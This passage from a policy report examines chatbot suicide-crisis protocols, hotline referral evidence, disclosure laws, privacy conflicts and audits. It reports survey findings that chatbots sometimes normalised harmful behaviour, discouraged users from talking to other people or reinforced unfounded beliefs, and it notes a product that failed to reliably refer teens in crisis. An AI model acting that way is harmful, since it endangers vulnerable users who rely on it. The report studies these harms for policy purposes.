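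The states are mostly challenging broad assurances that a product is safe. No ruling so far has addressed a claim that an operator promised a particular response to suicidal users and failed to deliver it.

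## Do published protocols and hotline referrals make users safer?

Crisis lines seem to help most of the people who contact them, but there is little evidence that an on-screen notice gets people to contact one. Publishing a protocol makes an operator's promises easier to check, though nobody seems to have measured whether it makes users safer.

### What happens to people who call

Some of the best evidence on the national Lifeline comes from people who called it in 2020 and 2021, before it became 988. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves "a little" or "a lot". About 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

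These figures probably overstate how much the service helped. When inviting callers to take part, counsellors left out those who needed emergency services, and about 30% of the eligible callers selected for interview declined or couldn't be reached. There was also no comparison group to show whether callers would have got through the crisis without the call.

The counsellor's manner seems to matter a good deal. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, worked through problems with them and helped them stay safe reported better results, including fewer recurring suicidal thoughts. Getting a referral to mental health services made no detectable difference. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes an earlier study in which only 41.9% of callers followed up such referrals, although the reviewers considered that study at high risk of bias.

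Text and chat services also have encouraging results. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Phone and text lines consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, but mostly in the short term. The exception was a moderated online forum where users supported one another; 35% of its users felt better afterwards and 12% felt worse. The reviewers want more randomised trials, which are hard to run when one group would have to go without help.

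Suicide statistics also offer some support for 988. From July 2022 to December 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide in the United States, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected from earlier trends, according to HealthDay. (PBS (2026) gives the ages as 15 to 23, which is too narrow for a total this large.) Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) overstates the evidence by describing the difference as 4,372 lives saved. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths* (2026) notes that the researchers can't say for certain that 988 was the sole cause.

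In the ten states where answered calls grew most, suicides in this age group were 18.2% below the expected number. They were also 10.6% below it in the ten states where answered calls grew least, so something else probably explains much of the national fall. The 7.6 percentage point gap is a better estimate of the extra calls' effect, though the two groups of states may differ in other ways.

### From the screen to the phone

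No chatbot operator seems to have published the share of users who contact a crisis line after seeing a referral. The nearest evidence comes from search engines, which began adding helpline notices to suicide-related results in 2010. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed searches on Bing and Google in four places, including the United States. Of the people who clicked a notice, 38.6% searched for suicide-related information again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain.

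The notices did no measurable harm either. But the researchers couldn't see phone calls, so they couldn't distinguish between someone who dialled the number straight from the page and someone who ignored it.

How a service presents a hotline number may affect whether people call it. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports a randomised trial in which researchers placed adverts on searches about suicide. Many people called the national hotline from the page the advert linked to, though most had probably already seen a hotline banner above the advert. The researchers concluded that the banner alone wasn't enough.

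Operators may therefore gain more by improving the referral than by improving detection. Suppose a chatbot has 1,500 users at risk in a week, its classifier catches 90% of them, and 3% of those who see the notice contact a crisis line, or about 40 people. Raising detection to 99% would add about four more, while raising the contact rate to 6% would add about 40. The 3% is invented, and operators' annual reports won't include the real figure.

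### What chatbot users say about referrals

Accounts from people who have turned to chatbots in a crisis give little reason to think that many of them then call a hotline. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), 53 US adults wrote about one such experience. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep.

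Yet 60% took some other positive step after the conversation. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). Many had gone to the chatbot because they feared being judged by other people or burdening them, and the same fears may discourage them from talking to a hotline counsellor.

The researchers recruited a small, unusual sample of 53 people who had already chosen a chatbot in a crisis, more than half of whom had never tried a helpline. Only four described active suicidal ideation at the time, and the researchers don't report how many people received a referral. Even if all 53 had received one, finding no callers would be statistically compatible with a true calling rate of up to about 6%.

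The larger survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* covered 202 US adults with recent mental health problems, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to nearly nine in ten of them, and most approved of such suggestions. But people who received them more often weren't detectably more likely to have contacted a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.66 to 1.86, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

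Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer looked more promising, with an odds ratio of 2.00 for contacting a trusted person. The chatbot may not have caused the contact, since people with someone to turn to may get such suggestions more often. Still, the result fits with what Ajmani and colleagues heard from 16 mental health experts, six of them clinicians, who recommended helping the user choose a person to contact and practise what to say. But advice to call a sister wouldn't count as a crisis referral in an operator's annual report, so an operator that wanted a high count would have no reason to offer it.

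The survey participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources came first overall. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. People without recent suicidal thoughts clearly favoured resources or a human over further conversation with the chatbot, but those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference. This may reflect help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, as *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* explains.

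About a fifth of participants had used a chatbot partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if she went into hospital. A hotline number doesn't solve that problem, and a chatbot can't help her find a way round it unless it asks about it.

Having staff contact users may work better than referring them to a hotline. Graupensperger (2025) found that contact from staff within 24 hours of a flag for suicidal ideation was associated with a 30% reduction in recurring suicidal thoughts. Graupensperger works for Spring Health, a mental health care provider, and the people staff reached may have differed from those they didn't. Most chatbot operators also have no care staff and may not know who the user is.

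### Help and harm from the same chatbots

Some users believe a chatbot has kept them alive. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents called it a "life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could ring their therapist. In the survey of 202 adults, 107 considered staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges very important, and 65 of those 107 said a chatbot helped them do so often or almost every time.

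These accounts deserve weight because people know something about what helped them through a crisis. But the researchers couldn't follow anyone who had died, and nobody knows what these users would have done without the chatbot. The same objection applies to the 88% of Lifeline callers who credited their call.

People with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from chatbots as other participants, but more harm. Two-thirds of those with active ideation said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those without it. An operator that looks only at average satisfaction could therefore miss problems among the users a crisis protocol is meant to protect. However, people in greater distress may recall or interpret conversations differently.

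A rule that made chatbots end every conversation about suicide would prevent some of this harm but also remove much of the help. About 16% of participants said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year.

### What publication can achieve

A published protocol lets outsiders check whether a chatbot does what its operator said it would. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). If OpenAI had promised a referral at a stated point in the conversation, testers could have shown exactly where the chatbot failed to provide it. Families could use the protocol to choose a product, and regulators could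 use it as a standard.

Writing the protocol may be useful even if hardly anyone reads it, because the company has to decide whether a wish not to wake up counts as suicidal ideation, what the chatbot does after a user refuses help, and who reads alerts overnight. Without a deadline, a company can put off these decisions until after a user dies.

The main objection to publication is that it puts candid operators at greater legal risk, because claimants can use a specific promise in court more easily than a vague one. Operators' lawyers will therefore tend to remove the details that make a protocol worth reading. Legislators could limit this by requiring every protocol to state the signs it covers, the response and its timing, the latest test results, and the product version.

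Small operators can still fill in required fields by copying someone else's answers. A start-up may well do better with a good copied protocol than with its own first draft, but copying becomes a problem when the protocol promises human review and the start-up employs no reviewers. Test results are much harder to copy honestly because they have to come from the operator's own app.

Referral counts create a different incentive, because an operator can look diligent by showing the hotline number to almost everyone. This may hurt users, since generic or repetitive replies were associated with worse outcomes after conversations in the 202-person survey, though the survey can't show which caused which. Hanson also worries about false reports overwhelming reporting systems. Crisis centres may struggle too if more users follow the referrals, since 71% of those that answered a federal survey already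 had staffing problems, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Reporting error rates and the share of users who tap the notice would make over-referral easier to spot.

Other disclosure laws suggest that both sides are partly right. Germany made large social networks publish counts of complaints about illegal content. In the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000, while Facebook reported fewer than 2,000, largely because its complaint form was harder to find. The counts reflected how easy the forms were to find more than how much illegal content there was. But publishing them exposed the discrepancy, and regulators fined Facebook €2 million the following year.

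When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, economists found that hospitals shifted operations towards healthier patients. New York's death rates also fell, but researchers still disagree about how much of that reflects better care. Chatbot operators could respond similarly, for instance by testing on easy conversations and publishing the high scores.

### The conflict with privacy law

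According to Hanson, Connecticut's general privacy law and Washington's My Health My Data Act restrict the use of inferences about mental health. Both states have also passed chatbot laws that require detection, so from January 2027 operators there must make inferences whose use another law restricts.

A court would presumably allow the detection that the state requires. An operator that wants to keep conversations to train a classifier or test its accuracy has a much weaker argument, because neither chatbot law expressly requires this. Without such tests, however, nobody knows whether the detector works. US health-privacy rules let an expert certify that the risk of identification is low, which can preserve more context than removing every identifier. But Hanson warns that a powerful language model might still identify people from their writing style.

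Ajmani and colleagues would resolve the conflict mostly in favour of privacy. They want operators to collect as little crisis data as possible, never train on it, and let users delete it, because a leak could lead to someone losing a job or benefits. Developers would then have to rely on simulated users, who may not hide their distress as real people do. A reasonable compromise would be to test on conversations volunteers donate for this purpose and keep only scores and counts for everyone else. But volunteers may not resemble the people most afraid of disclosure, so even this test would probably overstate how well the detector works.

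Privacy also affects whether people speak up. Participants in the 202-person survey ranked honesty about privacy limits second among seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot, well above warmth. A protocol that states who can read a flagged conversation, how long the company keeps it, and whether the company may call the police could help users decide what to disclose. Some would surely disclose less after reading it, but they would at least know the risk of disclosing.

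### Audits, safe harbours and a duty of care

Child-safety advocates object mainly to untested products reaching children. In California, industry groups complained about compliance costs and lawsuits over trivial glitches, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that a vague duty to have a "protocol" regulates speech. Clinicians tend to ask what happens after a chatbot shows the hotline number, and what is stopping the person from seeking help.

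Audits would address part of the first concern, because an auditor can examine a product without making users' conversations public. But auditors need a detailed standard, since confirming that a company follows a vague policy establishes very little. Clinicians don't yet have such a standard on some points, such as how often a chatbot should repeat a referral after the user refuses. California's first audits, which cover only children's safety, aren't due until 2029.

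Hanson wants policymakers to clarify safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions. A company might be more willing to publish a 90% detection rate if the 10% of cases it missed didn't automatically become evidence against it. It is hard to decide which methods should qualify, since no detector has the kind of validation that clinicians expect. If legislators named a particular method, they might protect an operator that had installed it badly.

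A better rule would protect operators that test their own product on independently labelled conversations, publish the results and fix serious failures. The protection should cover individual misses, but not false statements or a known weakness that managers ignore. It should lapse when the operator changes its model and resume once the operator repeats the test. A state or non-profit could run a shared test for small companies that can't afford their own.

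Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that Congress impose a duty of care on developers and operators. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products for child safety and report the results publicly. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

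A general duty would remove much of the advantage of vague wording, because a company would owe it regardless of what it published. The industry would probably reply that "reasonable" is vague too, and that a jury will judge a company's choices after a tragedy, when the danger looks obvious. Fearing such a verdict, operators could make chatbots refuse any conversation about suicide. Unless courts also treated abandoning a user in crisis as a foreseeable harm, the duty could make refusal the safest legal choice even though it is bad clinical practice. The proposal also covers only minors, so it wouldn't have helped someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29.

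The group believes OpenAI could probably have caught the failures in ChatGPT for Teens if the law had required a risk assessment. That may be too optimistic, since OpenAI already tests its models on conversations about suicide and publishes some results. A legal duty to fix any problems the tests find before release would probably matter more than another test.

Compensation through lawsuits also depends on the company having money to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Bankruptcy usually pauses private suits and leaves injured people to compete with other creditors, while a new owner may keep using the technology.
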